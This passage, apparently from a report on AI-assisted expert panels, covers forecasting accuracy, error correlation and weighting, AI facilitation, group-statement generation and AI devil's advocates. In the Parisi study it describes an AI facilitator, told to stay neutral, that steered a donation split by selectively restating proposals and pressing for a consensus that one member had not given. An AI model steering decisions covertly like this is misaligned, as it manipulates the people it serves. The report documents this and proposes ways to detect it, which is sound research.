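| Group median, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The researchers found no consistent harm to the crowd's accuracy. With the bitcoin question excluded, however, the poor assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. A plausible explanation is that unaided guesses were too high about as often and as much as they were too low, so the errors largely cancelled out, whereas the poor assistant overestimated on every question. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only five questions. Specialists would probably gain less from a poor assistant than these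 lay people did, because their estimates start closer to the truth. Their median could still become less accurate if they all moved in the assistant's direction.

How people use the model may matter more than whether they have one. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study in which teams of three answered forecasting questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Each person entered an individual forecast. Ming then sorted those with access to a model into three groups by how they had worked.

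| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| Deferred to the model | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to rubber-stamp their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Of the 42 people with a model, 33 deferred or rubber-stamped. Those who deferred did worse than the models alone, and those who rubber-stamped did worse than the score of 25 they would have earned by always answering 50%. The average score for all 42 was just under 14, hardly better than for people without a model. Ming's paper describes the best group as matching or even exceeding the market, but that group's average score was slightly worse than the market's.

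The two smaller groups had nine people each, so these results can only suggest what to test next. The people who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other perspectives, so the pilot can't show whether their results came from the method or from these traits. The market's prices were public, and anyone who looked them up could have scored about as well as the best group. Ming is preparing a larger study. If the pattern holds, a panel should be as wary of a member who cites the model to support a view they already hold as of one who copies the model.

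### Do the errors coincide?

A panel might consult several models, or have each member consult a different one, so that the models' errors cancel out. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated on 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast probability. The correlations between the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

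The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is hard to interpret, because part of every error on a yes/no question is the luck term in the Brier score. Suppose every event has a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters miss it by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The outcome adds the same random amount to both errors, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while each forecaster's own mistakes add only 0.01. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.21/0.22, or 0.95, even though their own mistakes are independent. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures contain a similar share of luck.

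All three models erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance that events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd. But the models are old and had to give a number without explaining their reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. The similarity between models seems more durable, since Aitchison and colleagues found closely correlated forecasts among much newer ones.

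Spiro's second study tested whether the models had influenced the crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' later forecasts. But the models were often right, so a crowd that only followed the news would have moved the same way.

To separate the two explanations, Spiro calculated three distances for each question, all starting from the crowd's forecast before the launch: how far the crowd had moved by February 2023, how far away the eventual outcome was, and how far away the models' forecast was. A regression then estimated

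crowd's movement = constant + b₁ × distance to the outcome + b₂ × distance to the models' forecast

Questions are informative when the outcome and the models' forecast lie on opposite sides of the crowd's forecast. If the crowd stood at 40%, the models forecast 70% and the event never happened, the distance to the outcome is −0.40 and the distance to the models is +0.30. The crowd should then have moved down if it was following the evidence and up if it was following the models. Over all 179 questions, b₁ was 0.061 and clearly above zero, which means that the crowd moved about 6% of the way towards the outcome. The estimate of b₂ was 0.023, with a 95% range from −0.027 to 0.073, so Spiro detected no separate movement towards the models.

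That is weak evidence that there was no pull. The study had only 23% power, so if the true pull were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it less than a quarter of the time. The test is weaker still because none of the three models existed in February 2023, so forecasters could at most have consulted an earlier related model. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who compete on accuracy, and their crowd forecast is a median, which a few people copying a model would barely move. An advisory panel of ten people who all use the same assistant has much less protection against the model's influence.

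In the third study, Spiro compared how far the models and the crowd overestimated the likelihood of events in five subject areas, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models had inherited human biases from their training data. Afterwards it was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases.

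Each of these correlations is based on only five data points, and the change between them was not statistically significant. One of the five areas had only six questions after the launch. Shared luck may also explain some of the early resemblance. If few of the predicted technologies happened to arrive on time, the models and the crowd would both appear too optimistic about technology. Spiro calls the analysis suggestive. It leaves open the possibility that a model will confirm a bias the experts already have, and a panel can check for that only by scoring the model and the experts on its own questions.

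### How much weight the less accurate judge deserves

Suppose that a panel has these scores and that the model is more accurate than the expert. Let the typical sizes of their errors be s_m for the model and s_h for the expert, and let r be the error correlation. As in the earlier condition for a plain average, both judges' errors average zero. If the expert's forecast gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

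V = w²s_h² + (1 − w)²s_m² + 2w(1 − w)r s_h s_m

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes V smallest:

w = (s_m² − r s_h s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r s_h s_m)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are identical. The weight is therefore positive whenever the numerator is, which requires

r < s_m / s_h

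An expert who is less accurate than the model still adds information if the correlation between their errors and the model's is lower than the ratio of the model's typical error to the expert's. If the model's typical error is 1 and the expert's is 1.5, that ratio is 0.67. At a correlation of 0.2, the numerator of the expert's weight is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the denominator is 2.25 + 1 − 0.6 = 2.65, so the expert gets 26% of the weight.

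| Error correlation | Best weight for the expert | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | about none | 1.00 | 1.34 |

The model alone has an error variance of 1. At a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives the expert a weight of −4%, which would shift the forecast slightly away from hers whenever she disagreed with the model. No panel measures correlations precisely enough to justify that, so the sensible weight is zero. The last column shows that a plain average can have a larger error than the model alone, which may have happened when Csaszar and colleagues combined their best model with the best investor.

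Shared luck leaves the weight unchanged because it adds the same amount to s_m², to s_h² and to r s_h s_m, and these additions cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. But it pushes both r and the ratio s_m/s_h towards 1, so a correlation of 0.9 on yes/no questions doesn't show that the expert is redundant. The panel has to compare the correlation with s_m/s_h calculated from the same questions.

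Small samples are a bigger problem. If the panel measured a correlation of 0.2 over only 20 cases, the expert's best weight could be anywhere from 8% to 35%, even if the panel knew the sizes of the errors exactly. But a moderate error in the weight does little harm. If the panel gives her forecast a weight of 26% and the true correlation is 0.59, the top of its plausible range, the combined forecast's error variance is 1.04, only 4% higher than the model's alone.

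In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a related problem in which a person doesn't know how accurate the model is on the task. They ask when a way of combining the two forecasts is certain to do at least as well, on average, as ignoring the model. If the person's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the model's forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better model or a less accurate person. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.8, combining the forecasts helped only when the person was less accurate than the model.

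They also found a correlation of 0.22 between people's errors and GPT-5's in forecasts of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments. On ForecastBench the correlation was 0.96, but this is hard to interpret because the human forecasts in that comparison had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% to every question would give.

In the social science forecasts, the model was less accurate than people, with a mean squared error of 0.0285 against 0.0104. Statistically rescaling the people's forecasts halved their error to 0.0052, and adding the model's forecasts reduced it only to 0.0051. When Byun and Wilder told the model to argue against the usual view, the correlation fell to −0.34, but the model became less accurate and the combined error fell only to 0.0049. A panel should therefore correct known biases before combining forecasts. If a model has overestimated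 the probability of yes/no events by ten points on past questions, the secretary can subtract ten points from its new forecasts, without going below 0%, and test the correction on further cases.

Finally, the formula should apply to the panel's average, not to each expert separately. Suppose ten experts each have a typical error of 1.5, compared with the model's 1, and a correlation of 0.2 with one another and with the model. Each expert is worse than the model, but the error of their average has a variance of 0.63, compared with the model's 1. The best combination gives the panel's average 68% of the weight and the model 32%, for an error variance of 0.52. A convenor who compared the model with one expert at a time might have dismissed a panel whose average forecast was better than the model's.

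### Median, weighted mean or full distribution

The five members of the drug panel estimated the chance of a liver warning at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, and the model's estimate was 0.30. The experts' median is 0.30 and their mean is 0.40. Weighting the experts' mean at 68% and the model's estimate at 32% gives about 0.37.

The median is the safest choice when nobody has a track record. A typing error, a wild guess or one member copying a model hardly affects it. Metaculus uses it to combine its teams' yes/no forecasts. But a minority can't affect it much either. If the most worried member went from 0.80 to 0.99, the mean would rise to about 0.44 and the median would stay at 0.30. And once more than half the members copy the same model, the median is that model's answer.

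A weighted mean can take past accuracy into account, and every member's forecast affects it. The panel needs enough scored cases to set the weights, and somebody has to fix them before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise, whoever sets the weights can use them to choose the answer. Weights based on overall accuracy can also undervalue a specialist. A liver expert may forecast sales and trial delays badly but still be the panel's best judge of what an enzyme reading means.

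When experts estimate a quantity, both the median and the mean of their estimates can mislead. If nine experts expect about 100 severe liver injuries per million patients and the specialist expects 1,000, the median is 100 and the mean is 190, a number that nobody on the panel believes. A panel can instead ask each expert for a probability distribution, which shows how likely she thinks each range of values is, and average the distributions. Metaculus does this for its teams' numerical forecasts. Suppose the nine each see a 1% chance of more than 500 injuries per million and the specialist sees a 90% chance. The median of the ten probabilities is 1%, but the averaged distribution puts the chance at about 10%, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to require monthly blood tests.

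### What a combined number leaves out

Panels with very different levels of agreement can produce the same mean forecast. Five experts who all say 0.40 have the same mean as the five on the drug panel, but the regulator can treat their 40% as a shared view. On the drug panel, some members may know something that the others don't. It could be worth asking them about it before deciding, because even the full distribution of forecasts doesn't include their reasons.

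Any one person also has little effect on a combined forecast. On the ten-member panel where the experts share 68% of the weight, each has 6.8%. If the liver specialist found the raw enzyme data alarming and raised her estimate from 10% to 80%, the combined figure would rise by less than five points. A reader who saw only that figure could mistake the change for noise and miss that the one member who had examined the data had reversed her opinion.

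An expert with a low weight can still raise a correct objection. The weight reflects how her errors compared with the model's over many past questions, so it doesn't account for what she has noticed about this one, such as that every trial ended after six months. Her colleagues can check that point for themselves, and it might change all their estimates, as well as the model's if they run it again with the trial lengths in the prompt.

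Keeping the separate forecasts also has a practical use. Once the outcome is known, the panel needs each member's original figure and the model's to calculate s_h, s_m and r for the next round. If the secretary kept only the 0.37, nobody could work out who had been right or whether the weights were any good. The combined forecast should therefore go to the regulator with the individual forecasts, the model's separate answer, the weights and the date the panel fixed them, and the reasons given by the members furthest from the middle.

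## Letting an AI facilitate the discussion

Averaging forecasts doesn't pass knowledge from one expert to another. The members have to talk for that, and groups are often bad at bringing out what only one member knows. An AI facilitator could help, but it also chooses which remarks to repeat and when to suggest that the group is close to agreement, so it can influence the advice without giving an opinion.

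### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three doctors have to choose between two blood thinners for their hospital. All three know that drug A is cheaper and that patients take it only once a day. Drug B has three advantages, but each doctor knows a different one: it causes fewer bleeds in patients over 80, it doesn't interact with a common antibiotic, and it has an antidote. If every advantage matters equally, each doctor favours A, because they know two advantages of A and only one of B. If they pooled what they know, they would favour B.

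Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Discussion should solve it, but a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each doctor has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, A's price will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The antidote will come up only 40% of the time, and all three of B's advantages will come up in the same meeting only 6% of the time (0.4³). The doctors also arrive favouring A, which makes them more likely to raise points for it and to discount new points against it.

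The drug panel would have the same problem if the liver specialist alone knew about case reports from transplant centres, and the statistician alone knew that patients with early enzyme rises had tended to drop out of the trial.

### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay tested facilitation on a hidden profile with 1,475 participants. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for an event like the Olympics. Ten facts described each city. With each favourable fact counted as 1 and each unfavourable fact as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But every member received a selection of facts that made the runner-up look best.

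Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw only an opening message urging them to share what they knew. The rest had either a sixth participant or GPT-4o as facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

Alsobay's preregistered test measured how many different facts each group mentioned. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one, without sending more messages. A likely reason is that 68% of the AI's messages addressed a member directly, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. The other comparisons were exploratory.

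| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Group chose the best city | Group would have chosen it by counting the facts it mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Opening message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Even without a facilitator, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to find the best city by simple counting, but only 31% chose it. Missing facts were therefore only part of the problem. Information about the runner-up, which everyone had preferred at the start, was also much more strongly linked to the final choice than information about the best city. Alsobay quotes an older paper by Alan Dennis to make the point that giving a group information doesn't ensure that the group will think about it.

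The differences in final choices could be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the gap between 23% and 31% is compatible with the AI's effect being anything from a 23-point loss to a 6-point gain. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about professional facilitators.

A different kind of AI facilitator may work better, as one did in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues. Their facilitator also challenged early agreement, whereas Alsobay's focused on collecting facts. Alsobay suggests alternating between collecting facts and evaluating them, or having the group rank the options in stages.

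### Steering without more agreement

A facilitator can also change what a group decides without changing how much it agrees. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three of the charities, chatted for five minutes and privately split it again. Every group worked under three conditions in random order.

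The first study, with 204 people, compared three models given a short instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 675 people, compared two facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no facilitator. One summarised members' views and pointed out common themes. The other, a troubleshooter, intervened only when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons.

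Neither facilitator in the second study significantly improved consensus. On a scale where 100 is full agreement, the groups' scores rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the troubleshooter. There was little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator already reached 100. The participants also had an incentive to agree, because the researchers had told them that groups with more agreement would have more influence over the final donations. Members of an advisory panel have no such incentive, and their disagreements are usually deeper.

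The money was nevertheless split differently with a facilitator. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the troubleshooter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. An equal split would have given each charity 33%. This analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 chances to find a shift. The reported p-values were below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests, but researchers still need to repeat the study and name the charity in advance.

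Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce ideas. Parisi and colleagues think that they steered groups largely by repeatedly restating splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. In one chat from the first study, a member suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for an orphans' charity. Another preferred 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The facilitator repeated the second proposal without mentioning the offer. The first member then said that 50% each would be fine too. The facilitator asked whether the group was comfortable with that split, although the third member had not named any figures, and the orphans' charity ended up with nothing.

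The shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more. If panels behave similarly, an AI facilitator would have the most influence on the questions members disagree about most. On the drug panel, it might repeat one member's passing suggestion of "approval with routine monitoring" until that became the proposal everyone had to argue against.

Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But immediately after each round, their ratings of how heard they felt were 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. Messages were no more evenly divided among members with a facilitator, and each group's members wrote about 14 per round in total, compared with 15 without one. A panel therefore can't rely on members' satisfaction to show that a facilitator has protected dissent. People who cared more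 about the allocations were more likely to want a facilitator, so committed experts may welcome one.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

An AI can also mediate between people who never talk to one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

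1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion.

2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from the opinions.

3. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.

4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, with equal weight for each member, and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several winners.

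5. The members rank these winners themselves, and each writes a private critique of the statement that comes first.

6. The machine writes new drafts from the opinions, the leading statement and the critiques, and runs the simulated election again. Members rank the new winners and then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator and received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critiques.

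The process also left groups less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may explain the convergence more than the AI does.

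### What a search for endorsement rewards

There is good evidence that the Habermas Machine's statements took account of minority views. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. That view had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the statements revised after members had written critiques. But members moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of their statements leaned that way.

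The weights come from placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". A lukewarm statement can fall at the same point as one that sets out both sides' reasons, so a higher minority weight doesn't prove that the statement includes the minority's argument. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view.

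Searching for endorsement can hide a disagreement. Suppose two members of a five-person drug panel want approval now, two want to wait and one is undecided. The model has three drafts: "approve now", "wait for twelve-month data" and "patient safety must remain central to the decision".

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Approve | Safety is central | Wait |
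| Two | Wait | Safety is central | Approve |
| One | Safety is central | Approve | Wait |

The vague draft beats "approve" by three votes to two, because the two members who want to wait prefer it, and it beats "wait" by the same margin. The machine's voting rule always picks a draft that beats every other one head to head, so the vague draft wins even though it is only one member's first choice. Every member can accept it, but the regulator learns nothing from it about whether to approve or wait.

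The machine doesn't have to produce such a statement. Tessler and colleagues point out that members may endorse a text because it fairly records a settled disagreement. A fourth draft saying that the panel is split over whether six months is long enough might have won, but only if the model had written it and the members had ranked it highly. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a statement can win everyone's support while repeating an error they all share.

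Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reviews critics of such systems and concludes that endorsement alone is too narrow a measure. In the proposed alternative, every draft must include at least one minority critique and a line naming the value conflicts that remain. The system then chooses among the drafts by

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

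Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main groups of opinions, diversity how well it reflects minority ones, and erasure how much of the important criticism it leaves out. Suppose the vague draft scores 0.8 on endorsement and 0.9 on erasure, while a draft that names the dispute scores 0.7 and 0.2, with everything else equal. The second draft wins if

0.7α − 0.2δ > 0.8α − 0.9δ

which simplifies to δ > α/7. Even a modest penalty for leaving out criticism would change the result. Somebody has to set that penalty, and doing so is a value choice. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before the discussion starts.

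The proposal still needs to be tested in an experiment. Its scores depend on software that measures how similar two passages are, and such software can rate "approve before the twelve-month data" and "do not approve before the twelve-month data" as very similar. So a panel would need people to check whether the text states an objection correctly.

### Looking for agreement or for missing views

In a small experiment reported in *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 master's students, split into four groups, discuss two disputed Dutch climate policies: compulsory energy improvements to homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each group discussed one policy with a consensus-seeking AI and the other with a diversity-seeking AI.

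The sessions lasted 15 minutes, and the chat paused every two and a half minutes for a message from the AI. The consensus-seeking version summarised common ground and remaining disagreements, then suggested a compromise or a next step. The diversity-seeking version looked for a viewpoint nobody in the group had expressed. It drew these viewpoints from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people and supported them with evidence from a prepared collection of documents.

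With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, while most groups became more moderate with the diversity-seeking AI. Students also found the diversity-seeking AI more helpful for bringing in new arguments, but not for making people treat one another more respectfully.

The study had only four groups, so one unusual discussion could reverse the pattern, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. It also had no discussion without AI for comparison. Like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own, so the consensus-seeking AI may have failed to prevent a shift that would have happened anyway. Making views less extreme is also a questionable goal for a panel of experts. If nine specialists lean strongly towards approval because the evidence is strong, an AI that moves them to the middle makes their advice worse.

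### Setting up a facilitator for a panel

The facilitator should be told to draw out the relevant evidence and list disagreements accurately, with agreement as one possible result. It should also be told to separate collecting evidence from weighing it, since Alsobay's groups often collected enough evidence but then failed at weighing it. If members have submitted sealed judgments, the secretary can give the facilitator an anonymous list of the evidence in them. The facilitator can then ask about anything nobody has mentioned, such as the length of the trials. Once the list of evidence is complete, members should compare the options privately before anyone proposes a conclusion.

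Sample sentences in the facilitator's instructions need as much care as the instructions themselves. Parisi and colleagues gave their summariser a sample sentence saying it seemed that "everyone wants to help people over planet", although several charities in the donation task protected animals or the environment. Nobody has shown that this sentence affected the donations, but a panel shouldn't take the risk. A sample sentence about "balancing access and safety" could suggest to a drug panel's facilitator how the discussion should end.

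During the meeting, the facilitator may ask questions, keep time and point out which evidence the group hasn't discussed. It should not propose a compromise or ask whether everyone is comfortable with one member's suggestion. If it restates one position, it should restate them all, at similar length and with any conditions. Its messages should be short. In Alsobay's experiment, the AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators, and participants found the AI more distracting. Some also disliked being called on in front of the group, so a private message to a quiet member may work better.

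An AI could also help people word their messages. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI that suggested ways to phrase messages. That person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither side's policy positions changed. A panel member could use such a tool to make an objection clearer without handing control of the discussion to the AI. Using the AI as a devil's advocate to argue against the group needs separate rules.

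To check for steering, a panel has to compare which way judgments moved as well as how close together they ended up. The cleanest method is to assign discussions at random to run with or without the facilitator. If the average judgments of different groups on the same question have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an organiser would need about 117 groups with the facilitator and 117 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. Each group counts once, however many members it has. A regulator could run such a test with volunteers on old cases, but not with its own panel.

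For a single panel, the transcript is more useful. Someone who didn't take part can count how often the facilitator repeated each proposal, and note whose conditions it dropped and which objections it never returned to. The secretary can also rerun the model on a transcript with the sides swapped, so that nine members want to wait and one wants approval. If the facilitator presses for a conclusion in the original but asks for more evidence in the swapped version, it is favouring approval.

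A human should chair whenever the panel must decide how to run its discussion, such as whether an objection is relevant, whether to ask the company for more data or when to vote. These decisions can settle the outcome, and members need to be able to challenge the person who makes them. A human chair is also better when the dispute is about values or members distrust one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that mediation through private messages may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. The AI can still help the chair by tracking evidence and who hasn't spoken. But a human chair is not a sufficient safeguard, since Alsobay's lay human facilitators didn't improve decisions either. The chair needs the same list of undiscussed evidence and the same limits on pressing for agreement.

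## Using AI to raise or protect objections

Even when a facilitator asks for objections, someone has to raise them. An AI model can itself argue against the group, or it can pass on a member's objection anonymously. Research on human groups suggests what each approach would have to achieve.

### One ally weakens a majority

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of male college students which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. Asch's 123 subjects were wrong 37% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% for people judging alone.

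Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but the error rate rose little with larger majorities. A liver specialist facing nine colleagues might therefore feel hardly more pressure than one facing three.

A single ally made a much bigger difference. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when a dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. But in one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and subjects began to conform about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally left the room instead.

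Researchers have repeated Asch's experiment many times, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. How people respond when the answer has consequences is less clear. *The power of social influence*, a replication of Asch's study, cites one experiment in which paying individuals for accuracy reduced conformity and another in which such payments increased it. Panel members also face harder questions than judging the length of a line, so Asch's percentages are a poor guide to how often they would conform.

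### Sincere and assigned objections

An ally makes it easier to disagree, but a good objection should also make the majority think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if the objector is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one person argued for a much higher award than everyone else. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group regardless of their own view.

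In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) recount that people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view. In a new experiment, they compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view nobody knew. Groups produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three. Apparently, even an advocate who believes the argument is less effective when it has been assigned. A chair who thanks the liver specialist for "playing devil's advocate" may therefore weaken her objection.

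An assigned objector can still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Schwenk which found that people made better judgments after hearing a devil's advocate than without one. This is compatible with Nemeth's finding, because Nemeth compared the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter rather than with no objector.

### What an AI's objection is worth as evidence

A model instructed to object would have argued the opposite if given a different prompt. The fact that it objects is therefore no evidence that the panel is wrong, and only the content of its arguments can help the panel. A person assigned to play devil's advocate has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

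A model that disagrees after judging the file in a sealed session is different. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the panel's majority is wrong. From past cases, the secretary knows that the model disagrees with the majority 60% of the time when the majority is wrong and 15% of the time when it is right. If the model disagrees, the chance that the majority is wrong becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

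An AI that always objects would leave the chance at 20%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a panel should check the model's sealed answer before asking it to play a role. If that answer differs from the majority's, the panel has a disagreement worth investigating. If it doesn't, the panel can still ask the model for the best case against the panel's own view, but the secretary should label the result as an exercise.

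### An AI devil's advocate in group decisions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They asked 350 people in 120 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone, then saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and answered again. The majority's answer counted as the group's.

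The researchers had deliberately trained the prediction model on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences. In the experiment's cases, the model predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. A good objector would have helped groups notice when not to trust the model.

In four of the five conditions, a second model, GPT-3.5, acted as devil's advocate against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either gave the group three short questions at the start or joined in throughout. In the second format, it replied only when a member argued for the position it was challenging.

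Only the interactive version that challenged the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points. The evidence is weak, since the result (p = 0.047) would not be significant after a strict correction for four comparisons. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants the prediction model had been trained on. None of the four versions clearly stopped groups from following wrong predictions.

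Challenging the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments weren't persuasive enough, or that the challenge made members less confident and less willing to talk. Newer models may argue better than GPT-3.5, but an objection they were assigned to make would still not be sincere.

The most accurate groups had the worst impression of their own work. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate, although their discussions were also much longer. Some members stopped listening when the AI repeated itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." Others mocked it for asking about facts that weren't in the file.

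Better timing may prevent some of this. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, a model checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds and rated from 0 to 100 how useful a summary, a nudge or a counterargument would be. The system sent a message only if the highest score was above 70. Counterarguments scored highly when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. Groups with this system chose the right candidate far more often, but most participants saw both summaries and counterarguments, so it's unclear how much the counterarguments contributed. The members also didn't all initially favour the same wrong candidate, so the AI rarely had to challenge a solid majority like the one the liver specialist faces.

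### Letting a junior member speak through the AI

An AI can also convey a person's objection to the group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one randomly chosen "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors would decide her bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed financially risky.

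Every group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own gentle counterarguments, usually as questions, after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own at its next turn. If the junior had sent nothing, the AI posted one of its own counterarguments. The seniors didn't know about the private channel, and every AI post carried the same label, so they couldn't tell the junior's objections from the AI's.

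| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and feel less marginalised, and some participants said the atmosphere became more open. The private channel, which was meant to protect juniors, had the opposite effect. Juniors typed more when they had it but didn't send more messages. The increase in text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that they participated more.

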